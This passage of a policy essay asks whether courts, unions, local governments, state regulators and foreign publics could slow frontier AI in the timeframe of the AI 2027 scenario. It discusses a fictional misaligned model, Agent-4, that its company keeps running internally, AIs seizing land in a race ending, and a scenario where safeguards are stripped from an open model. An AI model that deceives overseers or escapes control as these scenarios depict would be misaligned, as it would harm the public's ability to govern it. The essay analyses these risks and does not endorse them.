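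Most forecasts of a backlash put it late enough for the reply to hold, if the explosion really takes a year. In 2026 Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that he wouldn't be surprised if that year's midterm elections were fairly quiet on AI. He said politicians in both parties were still avoiding the subject and would study the results before taking it up in the 2027 Congress. The election in McGuire's forecast comes a year later. Kokotajlo's group now thinks AI may well be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 begins. The backlash could be as fierce as Leicht, McGuire and the *Artificial Debates* blogger expect and still arrive after the research is finished.

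The public has even less influence if, by Leicht's own argument, decisions made years earlier fix most of the supply of computing power. A moratorium on new data centres in 2027 would then do little to slow the research under way that year. To matter within months, public pressure would have to reach people who can stop an existing model, namely the President, the company's leaders or the staff who run it.

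Those leaders sound different from the ones in *AI 2027*, who ask the President why anyone would stop while winning. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. If they meant it, public pressure would meet less resistance. But Anthropic released its next model in November, and employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

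## Courts, unions and local governments

A judge can order an AI company to stop doing something even if its executives object, and the person asking for the order needs only a lawyer and a legal claim. Unions and local governments can also act without the support of a national majority. A few thousand workers can shut down a studio's productions, and a five-member county board can refuse to rezone a field. AI 2027 sets the courts aside in a footnote and leaves out unions and local governments. By December 2026 people had used all three against the AI industry or its customers, winning mostly money, contract terms and delays.

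### Lawsuits over data

People who sue an AI company usually want damages (payment for harm) or an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop). Copyright owners have a claim on text that AI companies can't do without, because developers train language models on it.

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books the company had bought was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. But he held that fair use didn't cover the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept. In July he let the three authors represent other owners of the pirated books, which greatly increased the damages the company could face. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top figure for deliberate copying. For the 482,460 works eventually listed in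 the case, the range was $362 million to $72 billion. In September 2025, three months before the trial, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files.

The company didn't have to destroy any models. It raised $13 billion from investors in the month it settled, and the settlement equals less than 2% of what it raised by selling shares in November 2026. Under Alsup's ruling, it could also lawfully get the same data by buying printed books and scanning them.

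An injunction against training would have hurt more, but plaintiffs have struggled to get one. Music publishers led by Concord asked for a preliminary injunction that would have barred Anthropic from training on their lyrics until trial. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, sixteen months after their first request, because the publishers had not shown they would suffer harm that money couldn't repair.

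The law is unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since the output could flood the market for the originals. Copyright law also lets judges order the destruction of infringing material, so a court could conceivably order a company to delete a model.

Other suits have changed products. After families sued Character.AI, blaming its companion chatbots for their children's suicides and self-harm, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

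### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The plaintiff in the best-known AI case of 2026 was an AI company, Anthropic. Its contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following chronology from the appeal judges' opinion. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

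Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon didn't have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully move to another supplier, but in her view it couldn't punish the company for its criticism. She struck down the designation in August, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

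The appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation, though the judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They wrote that they "do not lightly override the Department's judgment" on national security, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, and on 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates the damage at billions of dollars in lost business.

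On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Lin's rulings protect an AI company that wants to limit what the armed forces do with its models. This helps people who want the same limits, but no member of the public could easily have brought the case. If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms, there would have been no case. The majority in Washington also accepted the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Judges who find that fear persuasive would probably hesitate to order a model shut down.

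### Strikes and contracts

Workers can withhold their labour, negotiate limits on AI in their contracts, or refuse particular tasks. The main precedent is from Hollywood in 2023, when about 11,500 screenwriters struck for 148 days and actors struck for 118. Under the writers' new contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, or count AI output as a writer's work to reduce someone's pay or credit. The actors won rules on consent and payment for their digital copies. Both agreements still allow studios to use AI.

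Video game performers followed with a longer strike, from July 2024 to June 2025. Their contract requires consent for digital replicas, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so employers can't replace strikers with their replicas. At the news company Politico, a union contract required 60 days' notice before management introduced AI that affected members' work. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract in its use of two AI tools, one of which published live summaries of political events.

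American dockworkers won more in less time, though their dispute was about cranes and other port machinery. About 45,000 of them struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified the following February bars fully automated equipment until 2030. They could close every major port from Maine to Texas, leaving ships without a convenient alternative.

These unions all bargained with employers that use AI or other automation, not with companies that build frontier models, and a studio that agrees to use less AI hardly affects what OpenAI trains next. The electricians and other tradespeople who build data centres may have more physical leverage over AI companies than any other workers, but their unions have generally supported the building boom because it employs their members.

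Mass unemployment may not strengthen the American labour movement, because it is hard to organise people over jobs they never had. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US put the American shortfall in white-collar jobs at 1.5 million against the pre-pandemic trend, and this shortfall comes from companies not hiring. Graduates who were never hired lack the former colleagues, and perhaps the union representative, that a laid-off worker would have. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and few of those do the kind of office work that AI threatens first.

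### The people who build the models

Employees of AI companies have much more direct leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was chief executive again within five days. The scene in *AI 2027* where staff protests save OpenBrain's chief executive is therefore quite realistic. But OpenAI's employees had a large sale of their own shares pending, and their threat protected Altman from a board whose job was to restrain him. Two of the directors who lost their seats were known for their concern about AI safety.

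Staff may also have influenced a contract in 2026. OpenAI took over the military work that Anthropic had lost and, by Anthropic's account, accepted weaker limits. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI had agreed to these limits because it "cared about placating employees". Amodei was angry with a rival and later apologised for the memo's tone, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI did go back to negotiate further safeguards within days, reportedly because the first set had failed to reassure the public.

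In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every month in June 2027, and removing all its human researchers would slow research by 50%. A strike by all of them would therefore leave the company making a year's progress every two months, about six times the ordinary pace. By September a strike would presumably slow research even less.

Real staff still had more leverage than that in late 2026, at least at Google DeepMind, where most code changes needed a person's help. Worried employees have an incentive to act early, because they can do the most to slow the research while the research still depends on them. That may be well before there is a scandal big enough to make most of their colleagues walk out.

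### Land, permits and electricity

A data centre needs land, building and environmental permits, and a connection to the power grid. Residents can object at a public hearing, councillors can refuse to rezone the land, and a state regulator can withhold a permit for the gas turbines that many sites use while they wait for a grid connection. Most objectors are worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and they can stop a data centre without agreeing about superintelligence.

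Their campaign grew quickly. In *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, Chang (2026) counted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans between 2023 and June 2026, most of them from 2026. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed one, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026).

Estimates of the effect of local opposition differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead looked at electrical capacity in gigawatts (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). It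 expected delays to only 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in places with moratoria, or 11%, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

Both counts can be right. SemiAnalysis found that most moratoria did not cover the site, permit or timing of the projects they seemed to threaten. A project stopped in one county also counts as blocked even if the developer builds it elsewhere. In August 2025 Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing land for a $3.6 billion data centre called Project Blue, and the developer went ahead outside the city limits with a design that needed less water. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis for about a year before the county permitted 15 of them in July 2025. It then put turbines for its next data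 centre just across the state line in Mississippi.

It is harder to move away from a whole state. New York launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found other governors and legislators hesitant to follow, but by October Oregon had frozen air and water permits until July 2027. Texas matters most because it is the largest market, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause in environmental permits for data centres on 21 September (*Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, Texas Public Radio, 2026).

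The Texas pause on data center permits was incomplete from the start. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order, though the agency said it was complying (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). By 17 November regulators were issuing permits again (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Abbott had lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a stricter pause. She has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January 2027 (Focal News, 2026, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*).

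Her moratorium could affect the supply of computing power, but probably not before 2028. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, calculate that builders had already started about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states in 2027. They forecast another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, nearly 30% of it in Texas and most of it not yet under construction. A freeze lasting until the Texas legislature's session ends on 31 May could delay up to 18 gigawatts. The amount actually delayed would depend on which permits each project still needed.

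Barkin and her colleagues worry much less about politicians who want conditions on data centres than about those who want a pause. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and keep building. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of new electricity generation for their data centres. There is no penalty for breaking it. If they keep it, households will be better off and AI will cost more to run, but the data centres will still be built.

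### State law and the attorneys general

States can also regulate the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with a British safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release and so tells the institute nothing. SB 53 closes that loophole, though the summaries go to state officials, not the public.

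The law is mild in other respects. Companies write their own frameworks, a violation costs at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. In early 2026 PauseAI's American branch asked him to investigate OpenAI for releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework seemed to require, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). The branch's director, Holly Elmore, thought the company was testing the law. OpenAI said it had complied. New York passed a similar act in 2025, after its governor negotiated away a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The act takes effect in January 2027.

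The federal government has repeatedly tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a judge or Congress to agree. Its March 2026 plan again proposed to pre-empt the states, this time alongside measures on child safety and electricity prices.

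State officials have changed how a frontier company is run without any new law, most clearly at OpenAI. OpenAI began as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of those states could object to its plan to free its business from the charity's control. They also had financial leverage, because the investor SoftBank could cut its commitment by $10 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. Charities and labour groups urged the attorneys general to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and in October the two officials let the restructuring proceed on conditions. One condition lets a safety committee of the charity's board halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

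That power would matter in an emergency if the committee were willing to use it. But it applies most clearly to releases, and the system that frightens people in *AI 2027* is one OpenBrain hasn't released.

### How fast the institutions move

In AI 2027, the public has about two months between hearing of Agent-4 and losing its last real chance of control. The table compares that window, taken as 61 days, with how long some of these tools have taken in practice.

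| Tool | Who can start it | What it reaches | Time taken | Multiple of 61 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Anyone with standing to sue | A specific act, such as running a model | Hours or days; lasts up to 14 days unless extended | Under 0.25 |
| Preliminary injunction | Anyone with standing to sue | Data, or the use or release of a model | 17 days (Anthropic, San Francisco); 495 days (Concord, refused) | 0.3; 8.1 |
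| Final ruling or settlement | The parties and the judge | Money, data | 171 days (Anthropic, San Francisco); 382 days (authors against Anthropic) | 2.8; 6.3 |
| Strike | Union members, usually once a contract expires | Staff | 3 days (docks); 148 days (writers); 320 days (games) | 0.05; 2.4; 5.2 |
| Local moratorium | A council or county board | Land, electricity | Often one or two meetings to pass | Under 1 |
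| State permit freeze | A governor | Land, electricity | Immediate; lasted 57 days in Texas | 0.9 |
| State law | A legislature and governor | Disclosure, fines | 265 days from introduction to signature (SB 53) | 4.3 |

A full trial could not finish in time, since federal civil cases that reach trial typically take around three years. A new statute is almost as unlikely to pass in time unless legislators treat the leak as an emergency. But a restraining order, a preliminary injunction, a walkout and a governor's freeze could all happen in the time available. Courts can even reach a final decision that quickly. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on 2 June, 55 days later.

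Suppose that, the day after the leak, a state attorney general asks a judge to stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4. To get a preliminary injunction, she has to show that she will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that an order would serve the public interest. The leaked memo would help her greatly in showing irreparable harm. Showing that she will probably win is harder, because no law in force in 2026 plainly forbids a company from running a misaligned model on its own computers. She might argue that Agent-4 is a public nuisance, or that OpenBrain lied to the state about its risks.

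The plaintiff would find it even harder to show that an order served the public interest. The Supreme Court set out the four-part test in 2008, in a case about whales and naval sonar, and sided with the Navy because it gave great weight to the admirals' judgement about training. The White House would support OpenBrain in court and argue that China was two months behind. The evidence would be highly classified, and an appeals court could within days suspend any order the plaintiff won. The cases of 2026 count against the claim in *AI 2027* that courts are too slow, but they tend to support its claim that courts defer too much to the President.

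Strikes face a similar obstacle. If a strike endangers national health or safety, the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president ask a court to suspend it for 80 days, which is longer than the whole window. George W. Bush used the act to reopen the West Coast ports in 2002. It couldn't stop individual researchers from resigning, which might be their strongest remaining threat, but by then Agent-4 could do without most of them.

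### Costs, products and research

By December 2026, courts, unions and local governments had mainly changed what AI costs, where companies build it and how they sell it. Anthropic paid for books it had pirated, teenagers lost access to some chatbots, and developers moved or redesigned data centres. Anthropic's research sped up over the same period. It might have sped up more without the lawsuits and moratoria, but nobody has shown that any of them delayed a frontier model.

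This is partly because most plaintiffs, strikers and councillors weren't trying to delay one. The authors wanted payment, the actors wanted control of their own faces and voices, and many residents wanted the data centre to be somewhere else. An AI company can usually meet such demands without changing its research plans, and has good reason to do so quickly, before these groups ally with people who want the research to stop.

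Computing power is the most likely exception. If Hinojosa keeps her promise and other large states follow, companies could have noticeably less of it in 2028 than they now expect, and they would have to choose between serving customers and training new models. This shortage would come too late for the schedule in *AI 2027*, but midway through a scenario that ran only two years slower.

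## Publics outside the United States

If American states refuse to host data centres, AI companies can look abroad. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for large sites in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, and Norwegian voters have some say over what Norway builds. In AI 2027, nobody abroad has that kind of influence. Foreign governments spy, complain or ask for a treaty, and foreign citizens hardly appear.

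### The rest of the world in AI 2027

In May 2027 the British government still doesn't know about OpenBrain's best models, despite the company's promise to share them. In August the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence allies (Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) limited access to some copies of Agent-3, hoping for their goodwill in a conflict with China. After the October leak, the allies realise that the US government has kept them quiet with limited access to obsolete models.

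In AI 2027, European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. These countries and the European Union have well over three billion people, but AI 2027 never mentions the summits again. This is odd, because the case for continuing to use Agent-4 depends largely on DeepCent being two months behind. OpenBrain's less worried staff tell the Oversight Committee that a last-minute treaty is unlikely, while Chinese officials are publicly asking for a pause. China had also approached American diplomats about arms control in August. A European leader could have tried to turn China's interest into an offer that the committee had to answer, but none does.

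Foreigners matter even less after the vote. In the slowdown ending, some European leaders call in February 2028 for their own AI effort, but their technology isn't good enough. The Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily, aware of "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". The Oversight Committee considers whether its AI should serve everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but it mostly avoids answering.

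In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs want land around the world for their robot factories by late 2029. This should give other countries bargaining power, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that more factory zones are "not a hard sell" because early investors in them are now trillionaires. Nobody in the scenario consults the people who live on the land.

### What other countries could withhold

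American AI companies depend on other countries for customers, chips, staff, labour and land, and elected governments control access to much of this. Anthropic said in September 2025 that almost 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Sam Altman has called India OpenAI's second-largest market. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips themselves, and two South Korean firms make much of their memory. Google DeepMind is based in London, where the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that about 300 staff wanted to join a union because of the company's military work. An OpenBrain modelled on DeepMind would have had to deal with British courts and employment law.

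People abroad have already used some of this leverage, with modest results. Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, campaigned against the amount of water a Google data centre would use. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit, and Google said it would restart the project with an air-cooled design. The developer in Tucson also kept its project and changed the cooling system.

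Data workers have had a harder time. In AI 2027, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars in early 2027 for people to record themselves doing long tasks, and uses the recordings to train its models. Real companies have hired cheaper data workers in poor countries. Kenyans working for the contractor Sama earned less than $2 an hour for labelling disturbing text for OpenAI. Moderators in Nairobi formed a union in 2023, and Kenyan courts allowed a group of them to sue Meta, but by then Sama was leaving the moderation business and another contractor was doing such work in Ghana. A strike in one country has little effect if the company can hire workers in another. It would have even less effect in AI 2027, where OpenBrain soon relies heavily on training data that its own models produce.

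### The reply from computing power

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that other countries matter little because they have so few chips. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain alone has 20% of the world's AI computing power, twice as much as all countries outside the United States and China combined, including Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf states. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly describes a contest in which the United States and its allies try to stay ahead of China and chips are the most important ingredient.

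The figures were a response to readers who thought AI 2027 had underrated China, and they show who could win a race but not who could obstruct one. A country with no AI chips could still refuse to supply a part that nobody else makes. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that America depends on TSMC and ASML, but places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because it relies on equipment from America and its allies, though an ally can change its mind. In AI 2027, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and the only people who discuss exploiting this are Chinese hawks who want action against Taiwan.

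Timing is a better defence of the scenario. An embargo can't remove chips that are already in American data centres. Kokotajlo's group expected the world's AI computing power to grow about 2.25-fold a year. An embargo that stopped this growth entirely would leave American companies with about 13% less computing power after two months than they would otherwise have had, and 56% less after a year. The Dutch and the Taiwanese could therefore badly damage a slow project but hardly affect one that was two months from superintelligence. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML makes part of its most advanced machines in California.

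China has shown that this sort of pressure can work quickly. On 9 October 2025 it announced much stricter export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic components. Three weeks later, under a truce, China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese-owned firms. The Chinese government acted without any visible push from its public, but the outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large lead in chips leaves other countries with no leverage over the United States.

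### Foreign regulators and American companies

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating frontier models. In July 2025 it published a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the parts of its AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code mostly added disclosure. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models before selling it in Europe, and they must report serious incidents by set deadlines, including five days for the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the EU deserves little credit for those. Nobody has shown that the Code made a company delay or abandon a frontier model.

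The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. At OpenAI's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion, or roughly ten days of its operating losses. The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market is a more serious threat, at least to a company that wants to sell there. A company can also choose not to, as Meta has done with some of its models.

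None of this clearly applies to Agent-4. The AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models that a company uses only internally, provided they aren't essential to its products and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. A lawyer could argue that a model used to design the next product is essential to it. OpenBrain would argue the opposite, and the case would probably still be undecided when the intelligence explosion ended.

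Foreign regulators have been faster and more successful with products already on sale. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real women and children made with xAI's Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Within days xAI's sister company X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. British and Californian officials were also investigating, so the change can't be credited to Indonesia and Malaysia alone. Still, public anger led governments to act, and the company changed its product in about two weeks.

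The US government can take this leverage away. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The models had been out for less than a week. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). In Canada, Rieger (2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*) treated the order as a question of who controls AI.

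Americans lost access as well, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from other users. That suggests giving up foreign customers would be costly for a company, which supports the critics. But the order also supports AI 2027's picture of the allies, because a regulator in Rome or Jakarta can bargain over a product only while the company is free to sell it there.

### What people abroad want

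Foreign voters will use their leverage only if they want AI to slow down, and many don't. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Adding the rest of the world to the debate might therefore dilute American opposition.

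KPMG and the University of Melbourne found a similar divide in a 2025 report on 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. A Nigerian or Indian government that tried to restrict AI might lose more votes than it gained, especially if people there see AI as a way to get better medical advice or schooling. But 70% of people across all the countries thought AI needed regulation, so people can trust AI and still want rules for it.

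Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. European leaders who called a summit like the one in AI 2027 would start with more public trust than the US government they were criticising. However, neither survey measured salience or asked about superintelligence. An Italian who worries about AI at work may have no view on whether a company in San Francisco should stop using a secret model.

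### Scenarios from Brussels and London

Europeans have also written AGI scenarios, and the public isn't much more powerful in them. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels began with 25 factors that could shape AI and kept nine. It treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, such as a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries, which gave 512 combinations. The centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and arrived at five scenarios, each with two endings. It also exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 team, so the two projects aren't entirely independent.

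Public backlash was one of the 25 factors but didn't make the final nine. The researchers defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. They left it out because it acts indirectly, by making a halt or a treaty more likely. This reasonably avoids double counting, but it means a scenario can include a treaty without the public that demanded it. The threshold is also extremely high, and a single country can restrict an AI product without such broad agreement abroad, as Indonesia did when it blocked Grok.

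The Centre for Future Generations warns that many people underestimate how strongly societies might resist AI. In one of its scenario endings, "Decentralised mayhem", that resistance comes too late. In late 2027, an American company releases a powerful model for anyone to download. Civil society groups renew their calls for regulation, but European governments are unconvinced because free models help them run public services cheaply. In December, a research group removes the model's safeguards. Hackers attack shops and local governments, and protests break out in major capitals, but the think tank points out that nobody can take the model back once it is on the internet. The American, EU and Chinese governments then hurriedly ban the open publication of large models.

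The public in this scenario responds late because a company published too much, not because a company kept a secret, as OpenBrain did in AI 2027. The European public also loses to its own governments, which had a warning and a reason to ignore it, so better information would not have been enough to help the campaigners.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is also a tool for testing policies, so it gives no probabilities and leaves out anything the British government might do in response. It scores each of its five futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including AI capability, adoption and global cooperation. In these futures, companies, the American and Chinese governments, hackers and employers take most of the actions.

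The British public is angry in several of these futures. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes unemployment to the level of a recession while most of the profits go abroad. There are large protests, and populist parties campaign against AI, which becomes the decisive political issue. None of this changes law or policy, because the rules of the exercise excluded such changes, so the scenarios are no evidence that real protesters would be powerless. The authors admit that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to government intervention.

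The public has more effect when it can act without Parliament. In "Slow Burn", considerable opposition deters some organisations from adopting AI and keeps it out of some uses in hospitals, schools and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar influence. In "Augmented Growth", the most cooperative of the five futures, allies agree on safety standards after dangerous accidents, and the text mentions no public campaign for those standards.

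The Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" resembles AI 2027 so closely that it hardly counts as an independent forecast. American companies merge into a partnership with the government, the Five Eyes allies get limited access months late, a leaked memo warns about the leading system, and officials dismiss the danger because of the race. There are mass protests, and Britain and other middle powers lose much of their influence. "Take-Off" makes one useful change by moving the take-off to 2029, which would give middle powers two more years to use whatever leverage they have.

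### China

Surveys suggest that people in China are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. In late 2025 the public relations firm Edelman found that 87% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Chinese respondents may be wary of criticising a technology that the Communist Party promotes, and online surveys tend to over-represent city dwellers, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

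The party has mostly encouraged this enthusiasm. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, leaders invited prominent AI developers to high-level party meetings and urged local governments to adopt AI faster, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It has also made some concessions to workers. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a ruling that a company couldn't lawfully dismiss a man just because AI had taken over his job collecting map data.

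Chinese citizens can sometimes force a much larger change. In late November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against the government's strict COVID rules, and on 7 December the government dropped most of them. The protests weren't the only reason, since the economy was suffering and the virus was already spreading. But a government that reversed its most prominent policy within two weeks might also respond to mass anger about AI.

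Official statements about AI safety say little about whether the public has a role. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". MIRI's July 2026 edition includes an official statement that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that China has meanwhile been closing the gap with American companies, promoting open models and building its own international governance body. This evidence makes the Chinese offer in AI 2027 more believable, though it doesn't prove that Beijing would accept a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the AI Futures Project now centres its own proposals on a joint regulatory regime with China.

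In the race ending, the General Secretary makes that offer partly because he fears an American attempt to overthrow him, and Chinese citizens play no part in his decision. They also don't react to losing their jobs, although DeepCent's models are only months behind OpenBrain's and could presumably replace office workers in Shanghai too. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues show Chinese citizens welcoming the treaty and later joining the revolution that the AIs have planned, but never complaining to an official or getting a policy changed, although Chinese citizens do both in real life.

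A discussion of AI 2027 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, had more than 155,000 views by mid-April 2025. Many commenters objected to China's role as the villain. One of them, Zhang Shengwu, argued that political instability and human behaviour could upset the timeline. Leicht made a similar argument in English that same week. Others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or suspected its authors of trying to influence American policy.

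People in China could open the scenario's website without special software, but Chinese media left out much of the politics. An article on two mainstream news sites removed every reference to China from the timeline. A video on Bilibili, China's equivalent of YouTube, covered most of the plot but skipped the protests of 2030.

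## Whether the story form favours elites

Hardly anything in *AI 2027* depends on what crowds do, so the Bilibili video could skip the protests of 2030 and still cover most of the plot. Its writers may have written it that way because they think a few officials and executives would decide what happens. But they also chose to tell a single storyline, to tell much of it through meetings, and to rehearse it in role-playing games, and all of these choices make it harder to include millions of people.

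### The arithmetic of a single storyline

In their reply to Yitzi, Kokotajlo and colleagues treated a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest as risks with a 30% chance each, too unlikely to include in the main storyline.

If a crash, a war and unrest each have a 30% chance and are independent, there is a 34% chance that none of them happens and about a 15% chance of each happening alone. A story with no shocks is therefore more likely than any of the other seven combinations, but would still be wrong about two times in three. Yitzi's timeline, which includes all three shocks, has a chance of less than 3%, and the authors joked that they weren't sure they were ready for that much excitement.

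The events probably aren't independent, because a crash puts people out of work and gives them a reason to protest. Suppose unrest has a 60% chance after a crash and about a 17% chance otherwise, which keeps its overall chance at 30%. The table compares this case with one in which the three shocks are independent and an extreme one in which they always happen together.

| Number of shocks | Independent | Unrest likelier after a crash | All three or none |
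|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 41% | 70% |
| One | 44% | 34% | 0% |
| Two | 19% | 20% | 0% |
| All three | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| At least one | 66% | 59% | 30% |

Linking crashes with unrest makes the quiet story more likely, which helps the authors, but it also doubles the chance of Yitzi's story. A writer who included the crash would then have to include the unrest. Some links work the other way, since a war might rally people behind the president and make unrest less likely. If no two of the shocks could happen together, the chance of at least one would be 90%, and the quiet story would be less likely than any of the other three.

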